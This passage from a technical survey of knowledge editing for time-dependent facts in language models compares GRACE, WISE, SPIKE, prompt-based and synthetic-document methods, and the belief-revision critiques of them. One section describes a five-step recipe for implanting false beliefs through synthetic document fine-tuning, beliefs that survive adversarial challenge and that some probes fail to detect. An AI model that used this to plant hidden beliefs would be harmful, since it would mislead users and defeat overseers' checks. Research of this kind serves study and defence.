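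If a new edit falls near an existing key with the same answer, GRACE also enlarges that key's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. This may well happen with two dated questions about one office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radii start at 3 and that the prompts for 2023 and 2026 lie 4 apart. Both radii shrink to 2. A reworded question at a distance of 2.5 from its key, which the original radius would have covered, now receives the original model's answer instead of the stored one.

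In their own tests, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that edits to a small T5 model carried over to rewordings of questions that GRACE had not stored. However, they had edited the model on other rewordings of the same questions, so each fact had several chances to match.

### WISE: an edited copy of one layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, store all the edits in a side memory, which starts as a copy of the second matrix in one MLP layer. They train the copy, $W'$, and leave the original, $W$, unchanged. A router then decides which matrix to use for each input. If $k(x)$ is the vector that enters the matrix for input $x$, the router calculates

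$$\Delta(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k(x)\|_2 .$$

This score measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. Training raises the score for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones. WISE records the lowest score among the edited questions and uses the copy only if a new input scores above it.

We can apply the rule to the two-dimensional ROME example by treating ROME's new matrix as the copy. The edited key (1, 0) scores about 2.83, the similar key (0.8, 0.6) scores about 2.26, and the orthogonal key (0, 1) scores 0. If the lowest score among all the edited questions is 2, the router sends the first two keys to the copy and the third to the original matrix.

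Wang and colleagues compared several editors on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The table shows percentages.

| Editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, in batches | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

GRACE was the most accurate on the edited questions but almost always failed on paraphrases of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that, in this kind of model, the vector for a single token is a poor measure of whether two questions mean the same thing. WISE was somewhat less accurate than GRACE on the edited questions but handled paraphrases far better.

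None of these questions tested dates. The router in WISE decides whether a question concerns an edited fact, but not which year the question is about. The answers for 2023 and 2026 both go into the side memory, which has to learn to separate them. WISE divides edits into groups and trains a random subset of weights on each group before merging the results, but it doesn't group the edits by date.

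### Both methods on dated questions

Huang and colleagues tested GRACE and WISE on the same 1,000 real changes from TimeConflict they used for PRISM Edit. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| Question | Unedited | GRACE | WISE | PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, dated | 9.5 | 95.1 | 9.0 | 59.2 |
| Current, dated and reworded | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 48.1 |
| Current, undated | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
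| Historical, dated | 15.7 | 96.8 | 15.5 | 60.8 |
| Historical, dated and reworded | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| Joint score | 2.9 | 93.5 | 2.9 | 37.4 |

GRACE's joint score of 93.5 is two and a half times PRISM Edit's. The two dated answers don't interfere with each other when each has its own entry. But on reworded and undated questions, GRACE scores exactly the same as the unedited model.

The matching rule explains both results. When the test repeats the stored prompt word for word, the activation equals the key, so GRACE returns the stored value. A reworded prompt produces a different activation. If that activation falls outside the radius, the original layer runs and the model gives its original answer. Identical scores on three sets of questions suggest that this happened nearly every time. Removing "In 2026" also moves the activation away from the key, so the undated question fails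 too.

A larger radius might cover more rewordings, but it would also cover more unrelated questions. For dated facts, the splitting rule also prevents a radius from extending more than halfway to the key for the other date. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the radii shrank in their test, so we don't know how much this affected the results.

GRACE also did poorly on some exact prompts. On the dated version of CounterFact, its joint score on Llama 3 was 34.2 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for PRISM Edit. On GPT-J, it scored 100 percent on the same benchmark but correctly answered only 20.7 percent of the reworded questions about current facts.

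WISE's results are harder to explain. On Llama 3, it scored slightly below the unedited model, although Wang and colleagues had reported 77 percent on edited questions with Llama 2. The router may have sent nearly every question to the original matrix, or the side memory may not have learned the answers, and either could have produced these scores. The settings that suited Llama 2 may also not have suited Llama 3. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against side memories in general.

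### SPIKE: making the date part of the lookup

SPIKE (Sparse Parameter-Injected Knowledge Editing), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper on temporal granularity, looks up the date explicitly in a table. Each entry lists a subject, a relation, a period of validity and the unit of that period (day, month or year), along with vectors that steer the model towards the new answer.

To find these vectors, SPIKE marks three positions in the edit prompt as anchors: the start date, the end date and the subject. It then searches for changes $\Delta h$ to the hidden states at the anchors that minimise

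$$L = \lambda_1 L_{start} + \lambda_2 L_{end} + \lambda_3 L_{subject} .$$

Each term is the cross-entropy loss for the new object at one anchor, which is small when the model assigns that object a high probability. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each anchor counts.

When a question arrives, SPIKE goes through these steps:

1. It extracts the subject and looks for it in the table.
2. It extracts the time and looks for a matching entry.
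3. It compares the relation in the question with the stored relation, and accepts the entry if their similarity reaches a threshold $\theta$.
4. It adds the stored vectors to the output of one MLP layer.

If SPIKE finds no match, the unedited model answers. In the last step, the new output is

$$h^l = N^l + W_{adjust}\,C(\Delta h)$$

where $N^l$ is the layer's ordinary output, $C$ controls the injection and $W_{adjust}$ is an extra matrix that projects the stored vectors. Although Zhao and colleagues describe the stored vectors as parameter increments, the formula only adds a term to the layer's output, so the original weights stay as they were.

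SPIKE worked best at layers 25 to 27 of GPT-J, and Zhao and colleagues chose layer 27, the second-to-last. ROME and MEMIT edit much earlier layers of that model. Because so little of the network runs after layer 27, SPIKE's vectors probably raise the score of the new name almost directly, without changing how the model recalls the subject.

### Days, months and years

The question "Who was president in 2025?" has two right answers, because the office changed hands at noon on 20 January. A test that accepts only one of them will mark the other wrong.

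Records that give only years also cause errors on more precise questions. Zhao and colleagues define a period as including its start but not its end. The records (Biden, 2021, 2025) and (Trump, 2025, –) therefore assign all of 2025 to Trump.

| Time in the question | Who was president | Answer from yearly records | Answer from daily records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Biden | Trump | Biden |
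| 20 January 2025 | Biden until noon, then Trump | Trump | Trump |
| January 2025 | Both | Trump | Both |
| 2025 | Both | Trump | Both |

Even daily records are too coarse for the day of the handover. The paper defines a period as excluding its end date, which makes "Trump" the answer for 20 January 2025, but its example gives "Biden" as the correct answer.

Questions and records often give dates in different units. If SPIKE finds no entry for the exact date, it tries a coarser date, going from 2025-01-20 to 2025-01 and then to 2025. Each step raises the threshold $\theta$ by 0.05, so the relation must match more closely when the date is less precise.

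This fallback can bring back the error that daily records were meant to prevent. Suppose the table records that Trump became president on 20 January 2025, and a user asks about 10 January. The day doesn't match, so SPIKE tries January 2025, finds the entry and pushes the model towards "Trump". The published steps don't check whether the date in the question is earlier than the entry's start date. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback can make timestamps ambiguous. It is also unclear from the pseudocode whether a question about 2027 would match an entry that starts in 2025 and has no end date. An ordinary comparison of dates would solve both problems.

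### SPIKE's results on MTKE

To test SPIKE, Zhao and colleagues built MTKE, a benchmark that covers 44 relations and draws on several public databases of dated events and facts. In one part, the old and new facts use the same unit of time. In the other, the units differ, so the old fact might have a year and the new one an exact day. Filtering the facts for GPT-J, the only model in the experiments, left 467 in the first part and 362 in the second. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

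| Editor | Current, same unit | Historical, same unit | Current, mixed units | Historical, mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND with METO | 81.80 | 21.84 | 79.56 | 26.52 |
| ROME with METO | 91.22 | 19.06 | 92.27 | 19.89 |
| MEMIT with METO | 85.43 | 26.55 | 86.19 | 29.83 |
| SPIKE | 84.37 | 85.01 | 75.69 | 80.66 |
| SPIKE without time anchors | 50.11 | 82.66 | 42.82 | 80.39 |

SPIKE's historical scores are about three times those of the best METO combination. Its current scores are 7 points lower than ROME's with the same unit and almost 17 points lower with mixed units. The larger gap is consistent with the difficulty of matching dates across different units.

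Removing the time anchors lowers the current scores by more than 30 points but hardly affects the historical ones. The anchors therefore help SPIKE produce the new answer, while the model keeps the old answer mainly because SPIKE does nothing when it finds no match.

The historical scores also roughly indicate how often the lookup fails. MTKE's filter kept only facts whose historical question GPT-J already answered correctly, so a method that never interfered with historical questions should score close to 100 percent. SPIKE lost about 15 percent of those answers in the first part and 19 percent in the second. SPIKE doesn't change the original weights, so the most likely cause is that it injected the new answer for some questions about the old period. Differences in wording between the filter and the test could also explain some of the loss.

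Zhao and colleagues report a measure called temporal consistency, which counts how many of the replies naming either the old or the new object match the right period. This is different from the joint score, which the separate scores imply is between 69.4 and 84.4 percent for the first part. Even the lower figure would be good, but, as with PRISM Edit and AlphaEdit, success on GPT-J may not carry over to newer models.

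### Putting the facts in the prompt

The simplest separate store is a list of sentences. A program can put "Joe Biden was president from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025" and "Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025" in front of the user's question, and the model only has to compare dates. If the question has no date, the program can add today's date. If the list is long, the program has to retrieve the few relevant sentences.

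Retrieval gets harder when a question takes several steps to answer, such as who was married to the president in a certain year. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) handles these questions by building temporal knowledge graphs, which store facts as dated links between people, places and other entities.

A model may also fail to use the facts it receives. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trained models to use them with a method called CoT2Edit. They had a language model write step-by-step solutions to questions that depend on edited facts, using about 3,000 examples from existing benchmarks. They trained the target model to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning with about 10,000 further generated examples to reward correct answers in the right format.

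The training happens once. To add a fact later, the user puts it in a searchable store. When a question arrives, a separate retrieval model finds the stored fact most similar to the question, and the trained model uses that fact to answer.

The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. IKE puts new facts in the prompt without training the model. LTE trains the model to use edits but not to write out its reasoning, and EditCoT uses a separate model to produce the reasoning.

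| Method | CounterFact, edited prompts | CounterFact, paraphrases | ZsRE, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 92.35 | 81.78 | 30.70 |
| IKE | 90.36 | 74.33 | 100 |
| LTE | 91.42 | 81.53 | 61.34 |
| EditCoT | 90.16 | 87.22 | 100 |
| CoT2Edit | 93.57 | 89.54 | 73.13 |
| CoT2Edit without training | 55.11 | 50.50 | – |

Unlike GRACE, these methods keep most of their accuracy when the wording changes. Without its training, CoT2Edit gets only 55 percent of the edited prompts right. But IKE reaches 90 percent without any training, so a model doesn't always need training to use a supplied fact. The untrained CoT2Edit may have often failed to produce the required format.

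CoT2Edit does worse than IKE and EditCoT on unrelated facts, possibly because its training changed some of the model's other answers. Another possible cause is that the procedure, as Fu and colleagues describe it, always adds the most similar stored fact to the prompt, even if no stored fact is relevant. GRACE, WISE and SPIKE all have a rule for when not to apply an edit.

These scores don't separate current answers from historical ones. A system that retrieves only one fact could retrieve the wrong one, because the sentences about Biden's and Trump's presidencies resemble both each other and the question. Retrieving every dated record for the office would be safer. Huang and colleagues did not include a prompt-based editor in their comparison, so TimeConflict has no joint score for this approach.

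### Lookup errors, storage and the old weights

Storing answers separately can introduce new errors, because the lookup may pick the wrong store. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a version of WISE with several side memories a perfect router, which always picked the right memory. After 3,000 edits, the average of its three scores rose from 0.73 to 0.82.

Defenders can reply that lookup errors are easier to find and repair than damage to the weights. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that a user can detach GRACE's codebook, inspect it and undo one edit without affecting the model. Better retrieval would also improve the answers without changing the stored facts.

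Storage is a problem for some designs but not for others. A GRACE entry contains two vectors and a radius, which comes to 8,193 numbers in Llama 3 8B, where each vector has 4,096. A million facts with two dated answers each would need about 16 billion numbers, twice as many as the model has. The same facts would take up far less space as text. The standard version of WISE adds only 0.64 percent to the number of parameters, however many edits it stores. But this fixed memory fills up, and WISE's accuracy on edited questions fell from 98 percent after one edit to 77 percent after 1,000.

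The extra processing takes time too. GRACE made a small T5 model about 1.3 times slower, and standard WISE added about 3 percent. In Fu and colleagues' timing test with ten edits, CoT2Edit took 1.93 seconds to answer and AlphaEdit took 1.60. But AlphaEdit first needed 199 seconds to make the edits, while CoT2Edit needed no editing time after its initial training.

A harder objection is that the weights still contain the old answer, so the model gives it whenever the lookup misses. For temporal facts, keeping the old answer is partly an advantage, and SPIKE relies on it for historical questions. But this only works if the model knew the old answer before editing. Llama 3 could not give most of the historical answers in TimeConflict before editing, so a separate store for that model would need to hold the historical answers as well as the current ones.

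The old weights also determine the answer to every question that the store doesn't cover. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The second-to-last pandemic should then be swine flu, but GRACE leaves the model's old answer to that question in place.

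## The case that editing a fact does not revise a belief

GRACE's wrong answer about the second-to-last pandemic illustrates a general complaint about model editing. Someone who learns of a new pandemic also revises the answers that depend on it, whereas an editing method changes only the one answer. Sceptics conclude that editing changes what a model outputs without revising what it believes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues make this argument in detail in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), although they want better editing methods and consider the research necessary.

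### What revising a belief involves

Belief revision is the philosophical problem of how a rational person should fit new information into what they already believe. The classical theory, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, covers beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't. When new information contradicts some of them, the person should give up those that explain and inform the least. Bayesian theories, which Hase and colleagues take as their standard, use degrees of belief called credences. A Bayesian updates all credences on the same evidence, so learning one fact can change the credence in any fact connected with it.

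An edit request supplies very little evidence and includes no source or conversation to clarify what its words mean. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect that fitting the weights to one answer will make a model revise its beliefs rationally, because predicting the next token in a fixed body of text never required the model to revise its knowledge as the world changed. They do note, however, that models sometimes learn more from informative sources than from noisy ones during fine-tuning, so they may have some ability to weigh evidence.

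It is also unclear whose belief an edit would revise. Models learn from many authors who disagree, and some researchers think that a model imitates whichever author fits the context and has no beliefs of its own. An edit might then change what the model writes when imitating one author but not another. Training a model to answer truthfully pushes it towards a single view, but nobody knows how far. Even a model with settled beliefs could express 80 percent confidence either through the probability it assigns to its answer or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit might change only one of these.

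### What follows from "X became prime minister in 2026"

New information often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be from the same country, that country could be the United States, Canada, or somewhere else. What a model should conclude also depends on its other beliefs, so a tester who doesn't know those beliefs can't always tell whether a surprising conclusion is irrational.

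The same problem affects an ordinary temporal edit. Suppose an editor adds the sentence "X became prime minister in 2026" without naming the country, which is the United Kingdom.

| Related statement | Status after the edit |
|---|---|
| X held the office for at least part of 2026 | Follows |
| The previous prime minister's term ended no later than 2026 | Follows |
| X was prime minister in 2023 | Does not follow, and the model's answer for 2023 should stay the same |
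| Britain held a general election in 2026 | Does not follow, because a party can change its leader between elections |
| X is prime minister now | Likely, but X may already have left |
| X lives at 10 Downing Street | Likely |
| X was in office in March 2026 | Undetermined without a month |
| The governing party changed | Undetermined |
| The previous prime minister left Parliament | Undetermined |

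The sentence doesn't even answer the undated question "Who is the prime minister?" An editor has to add that X is still in office, as PRISM Edit does by training on an undated prompt.

This objection is weaker for real changes than for invented ones. If the moon were made of cheese, nobody could say what else would be different. But when a prime minister takes office, an editor can look up the party and the exact date and add them. Many editing benchmarks use false facts that conflict with much of what a model has learned. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of edits whose subject and original object appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. The share was 10.16 percent in CounterFact and 38.43 percent in MQuAKE-CF, another set of false facts, compared with 0.39 percent in their own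 set of fictional events for 2030 to 2035.

### A test against a Bayesian standard

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that they could specify exactly what an edited model should answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that a person's place of education makes certain occupations more likely. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on simple sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences.

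The Bayesian model works by counting. If $c(o)$ is the number of sentences that give subject $s$ the object $o$ for relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s,r) = \frac{1+c(o)}{\sum_{o'}\big(1+c(o')\big)} .$$

For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possible values of the first fact:

$$p(o_d \mid s,r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s,r_u) .$$

Here $u$ marks the first fact, such as a person's school, and $d$ the dependent one, such as an occupation.

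Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two schools. Eight sentences say that Arthur Green attended the architecture school, and none say that he attended the law school. The probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10. An edit now moves him to the law school. The edit counts as a number of new sentences, either 1,000 or just enough to raise the new school's probability to 95 percent, which here takes 170. If 80 percent of the architecture school's former students are architects, compared with 5 percent of the law school's, the probability that Green is an architect should fall from

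$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.725 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0875 .$$

Hase and colleagues edited their transformer by fine-tuning the MLP matrices that ROME rewrites, with an update limited to rank one. The table shows the results for edits that should also change the answer to a dependent question.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
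| Edited fact, correct answers | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, correct answers | 97% | 1% |
| Dependent fact, average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Edited relation for another subject, correct answers | 91% | 90% |

In these cases the edit changes the right answer to the dependent question, so the accuracy of a model that kept its old answer would fall from 97 percent to nearly zero. The edited model's accuracy fell almost exactly that far. The edit worked and did not affect other subjects, but the model would not have changed its answer about Green's occupation to fit his new school.

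This was a tiny model trained on formulaic sentences. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

### Measuring how deeply a model holds a fact

A test with real language models came a year later. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They measure it in three ways:

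- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives a challenge. The researchers tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find the error in a text, or have a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
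- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements. The researchers test this with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations.

"Believe It or Not" implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It compared AlphaEdit, fine-tuning on many invented documents, and prompting with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts written by another model.

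### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to reproduce the way a model learns facts in its original training. It has five steps:

1. The researchers prepare several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each kind, and writes the documents.
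3. The language model criticises and revises each document. Consistency with the original description and clear statements of the fact matter more than realism.
4. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
5. They fine-tune the target model to predict the next token in 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, leaving the marker out of the loss.

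The description in the first step can specify many of the consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves out. But the synthetic documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, whereas ROME needs one sentence and about two seconds. Models usually start to give the implanted answer after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Which method implants a fact most deeply?

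Both prompting and synthetic documents led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks, while AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but applied the fact less in other contexts.

Prompting and synthetic documents differed more when a model argued against the fact. Prompted models often abandoned it, but models trained on documents usually defended it and rarely changed their answers. Having Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering also made little difference.

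Ordinary probes classified most facts implanted by either method as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted false facts from true ones, some of which they had also implanted. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes caught most of the false facts. But when the facts were implanted with synthetic documents, the probes missed every event set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. A fact that a probe can detect may still function as a belief, because the probe might be responding to quirks of synthetic documents, such as more words that express surprise.

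The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These results are good evidence that synthetic documents implant facts more deeply than prompts do. The comparison with AlphaEdit is less fair, since the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into short claims before AlphaEdit could use it. Giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't help, but a change of office-holder fits its format much better than these stories do. The robustness tests used false claims, so a model that gives one up after thinking about it may be reasoning well.

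Events after the training cutoff are the closest match to temporal edits, but the results for them are hard to interpret. Many of the false versions were denials that a surprising event, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, had happened. The unedited model already tended to treat these denials as true, because its training data predated the event. A temporal edit usually has to do the opposite and make the model treat a change as true.

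### Synthetic text for facts that change over time

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used closely related methods for temporal facts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,819 changes from AToKE. For each change, they wrote four sentences, stating the old and new facts once with explicit dates and once with relative times. They paraphrased each sentence ten times and added questions with answers.

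They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, in this case the reference answer over the model's own. But in 85 percent of the pairs, the model's own answer was correct and differed only in style, so ordinary DPO trained the model to avoid correct answers. Their version, SD-DPO, reverses the preference in those pairs and gives them a weight of 0.148/0.852, or about 0.17, so that the effects of style roughly cancel out. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

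| Training | Current, dated | Historical, dated | Current, relative time | Historical, relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Synthetic text | 90.5 | 78.2 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| Synthetic text, then ordinary DPO | 60.8 | 82.3 | 63.3 | 88.7 |
| Synthetic text, then SD-DPO | 98.5 | 95.4 | 98.9 | 99.8 |

If the two dated scores cover the same facts, the joint score after SD-DPO must be at least 93.9 percent. METO's best historical score on single edits was about 30 percent, but Yin and colleagues used an older model and a different procedure. SD-DPO, like PRISM Edit, also trained the model on the old facts, so the historical scores aren't evidence that the model kept what it knew before. The SD-DPO results come from one training run.

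Yamamoto and Kawahara used paraphrases and questions, but Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implant facts more deeply. Zheng and colleagues came closer to using varied documents by training models on synthetic news articles of about 1,000 words, followed by DPO. Accuracy on questions about their fictional future events was about 14 points higher than with earlier methods. But when an event changed a fact about an existing person or place, they trained the model to avoid the outdated answer, which might suppress an answer that is still correct for historical questions. Neither Yamamoto and Kawahara nor Zheng and colleagues challenged their models over several turns or probed their activations, so it is unknown how deeply their methods implant dated facts.

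Each new set of facts also needs another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. The trained model should treat any new fact stated there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, Qwen3-8B did so 86 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before the training. It also kept more of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single fact tends to damage.

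However, this model gave way more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact. It also did worse on events after its training cutoff, often citing the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model's lack of earlier knowledge about those events. The same difficulty would affect most temporal updates.

### When the old answer returns

An edit can pass the usual tests and still fail in a slightly different context. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edited Llama 3 model correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model answers "Joe Biden" again. Repeating the old answer, or putting a Wikipedia summary about it before the prompt, can have the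 same effect.

With the Wikipedia summaries, models edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer in 72.53 percent of cases, although every edit had succeeded on the ordinary prompt. This figure probably overstates how often the problem occurs, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that met their definition of superficial editing. But the contexts that trigger it are ordinary. For example, conversations about a new president will often mention the previous one.

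Xie and colleagues traced the failure to two places. In the early layers, the added text weakens the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer doesn't build up there. In later layers, certain attention heads bring information about the old answer to the final position, where the old answer can become more probable than the new one. Intervening on these components changed the model's answers, which is better evidence of their role than a correlation would be.

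Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old answer survives inside edited models. They searched for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different ROME or MEMIT edits. In three models, removing between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in an edited layer made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68 to 82 percent of edits not used in the search. According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much, which keeps the model from retrieving the old answer but does not erase it.

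An old answer that survives in this way could be useful after a temporal update, but ROME's poor historical score in AToKE suggests that a date in the prompt is rarely enough to make the model give it. Mentioning the old name can be enough, even when the question is about the present.

### The editors' reply

Defenders of editing can reply that many uses need only reliable answers. A program that helps people write to their government has to name the current minister, and its users don't care whether the model has also revised its related beliefs. If a fact that depends on the edited one matters, the editor can add it too.

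They can also point out that unedited models aren't fully coherent either. The transformer that Hase and colleagues trained had an average error of 0.22 before editing, and 0.23 after, on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, found a similar problem in ordinary language models. They gave models correct, updated facts in the prompt and asked questions that needed several steps, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. The extra facts helped surprisingly little, and some models did worse with them. The models failed partly because they ignored the new facts and partly because they reasoned poorly after accepting them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

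This reply largely answers the demand for full coherence. It also weakens the argument from undetermined consequences, which applies mainly to single-sentence requests. An editor who supplies more facts, or thousands of documents, leaves fewer consequences undetermined but gives up much of the speed and low cost that made editing attractive.

The reply works less well for facts that depend on the edited one. In the artificial world, the unedited model answered 97 percent of those questions correctly, so the edit itself created the inconsistency. Nor does the reply cover superficial editing. A model that returns to the previous president after a mention of his name is unreliable even for someone who only wants correct answers. The same is true of a model that gives the new answer even when the question contains the word "not", a failure reported by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model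 Editing Built on Sand?*

Researchers can test for these failures without settling whether language models have beliefs at all. For a temporal fact, a fair test would press the model on whether Biden was really president in 2023, then on whether Trump is really president now, and check that challenging either answer does not change the other.

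## Does knowing where a fact is processed tell you where to edit it?

An edited model can go back to naming the previous president because the edit changes earlier layers but leaves the old answer in place, and attention heads in later layers retrieve it. The location of an edit therefore matters. Locate-then-edit methods use causal tracing to choose where to edit, assuming that the right weights to change are the ones that store the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this assumption fact by fact.

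### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts and found that tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Tracing results for individual facts vary much more. In GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9 (counting the first layer as 1), but tracing places many facts outside that range, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If location matters for editing, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts that tracing places near layer 6.

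The researchers chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, so that there was something to locate. They took two measurements for each fact at each layer. One was the tracing effect as a fraction of the damage done by the noise. In the made-up Seattle example, restoring one activation recovers 0.35 of a loss of 0.70, so the fraction is 0.5. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and kept the highest value over all tokens. The other measurement was ROME's rewrite score when it edited that layer:

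$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{after}(o_{new}) - p_{before}(o_{new})}{1 - p_{before}(o_{new})}$$

An edit that raises the new object's probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

The correlation between the two measurements was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. ROME did not work better on the facts that tracing placed at the edited layer.

The researchers then used regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The table shows the percentage of the variation in ROME's scores that each regression explains.

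| Score | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbouring subjects | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks. ROME averaged 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except layer 28, the last one. Suppose that eight layers scored 0.98 and layer 28 scored zero. The variance between layers would be

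$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot 0.98^2 \approx 0.095,$$

and the reported regression errors imply a total variance of about 0.10. One useless layer could therefore account for nearly all of the 94.7 percent. Among the other eight layers, the scores are so high that there is hardly any variation for tracing to predict.

Paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more. The choice of layer matters less for these scores, but tracing still adds only 2.4 percentage points. The finding that tracing adds little therefore holds, but the claim that the layer explains almost everything depends on a score that reaches its maximum at nearly every layer.

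### Looking for a task where tracing helps

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, since tracing measures how a model recalls a true one. The researchers therefore tried other tasks, including fact erasure, which means making the true answer less probable. For erasure, the tracing effect added at most 0.3 points to what the layer already explained, across four editing methods, even though knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with deleting it.

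The task closest to tracing is fact forcing. The editor adds noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and changes the weights until the model gives the right answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent. With fine-tuning, it explained about 10 percent of the variation in success by itself, and adding it to the edited layer as a predictor raised the explained variation by up to 3.2 percentage points. This has little practical use, since no one needs a model to answer questions when the subject is obscured by noise.

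The researchers also checked whether this result arises because facts are spread so widely that every edit affects part of them. They repeated the regression for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and adding the tracing effect raised the share of variance explained only from 92.7 to 92.9 percent. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE questions, and for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

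### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit a difficulty, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily damages a transformer badly. The two papers disagree about the effect of swapping, as Meng and colleagues had drawn on evidence that it changes little.

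*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a rank-one edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights never stored the fact. A dormant pathway is a direction in the model's activations that normally has no effect on an answer but would change it if activated. The paper also argues that MLP layers between two communicating components are likely to contain such directions, which would explain why edits work in so many layers.

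### What tracing can still tell an editor

Tracing has helped with choices broader than which layer to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* acknowledges this, but notes that comparing results fact by fact would give stronger evidence than the averages.

Another reply is that causal tracing finds the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer and turn it into output. By its count, causal tracing selects a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components, and it argues that edits to the weights selected this way are less robust. If so, better localisation could still improve editing. The count measures only what tracing selects, and the distinction between lookup and extraction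 comes from the paper's own analysis.

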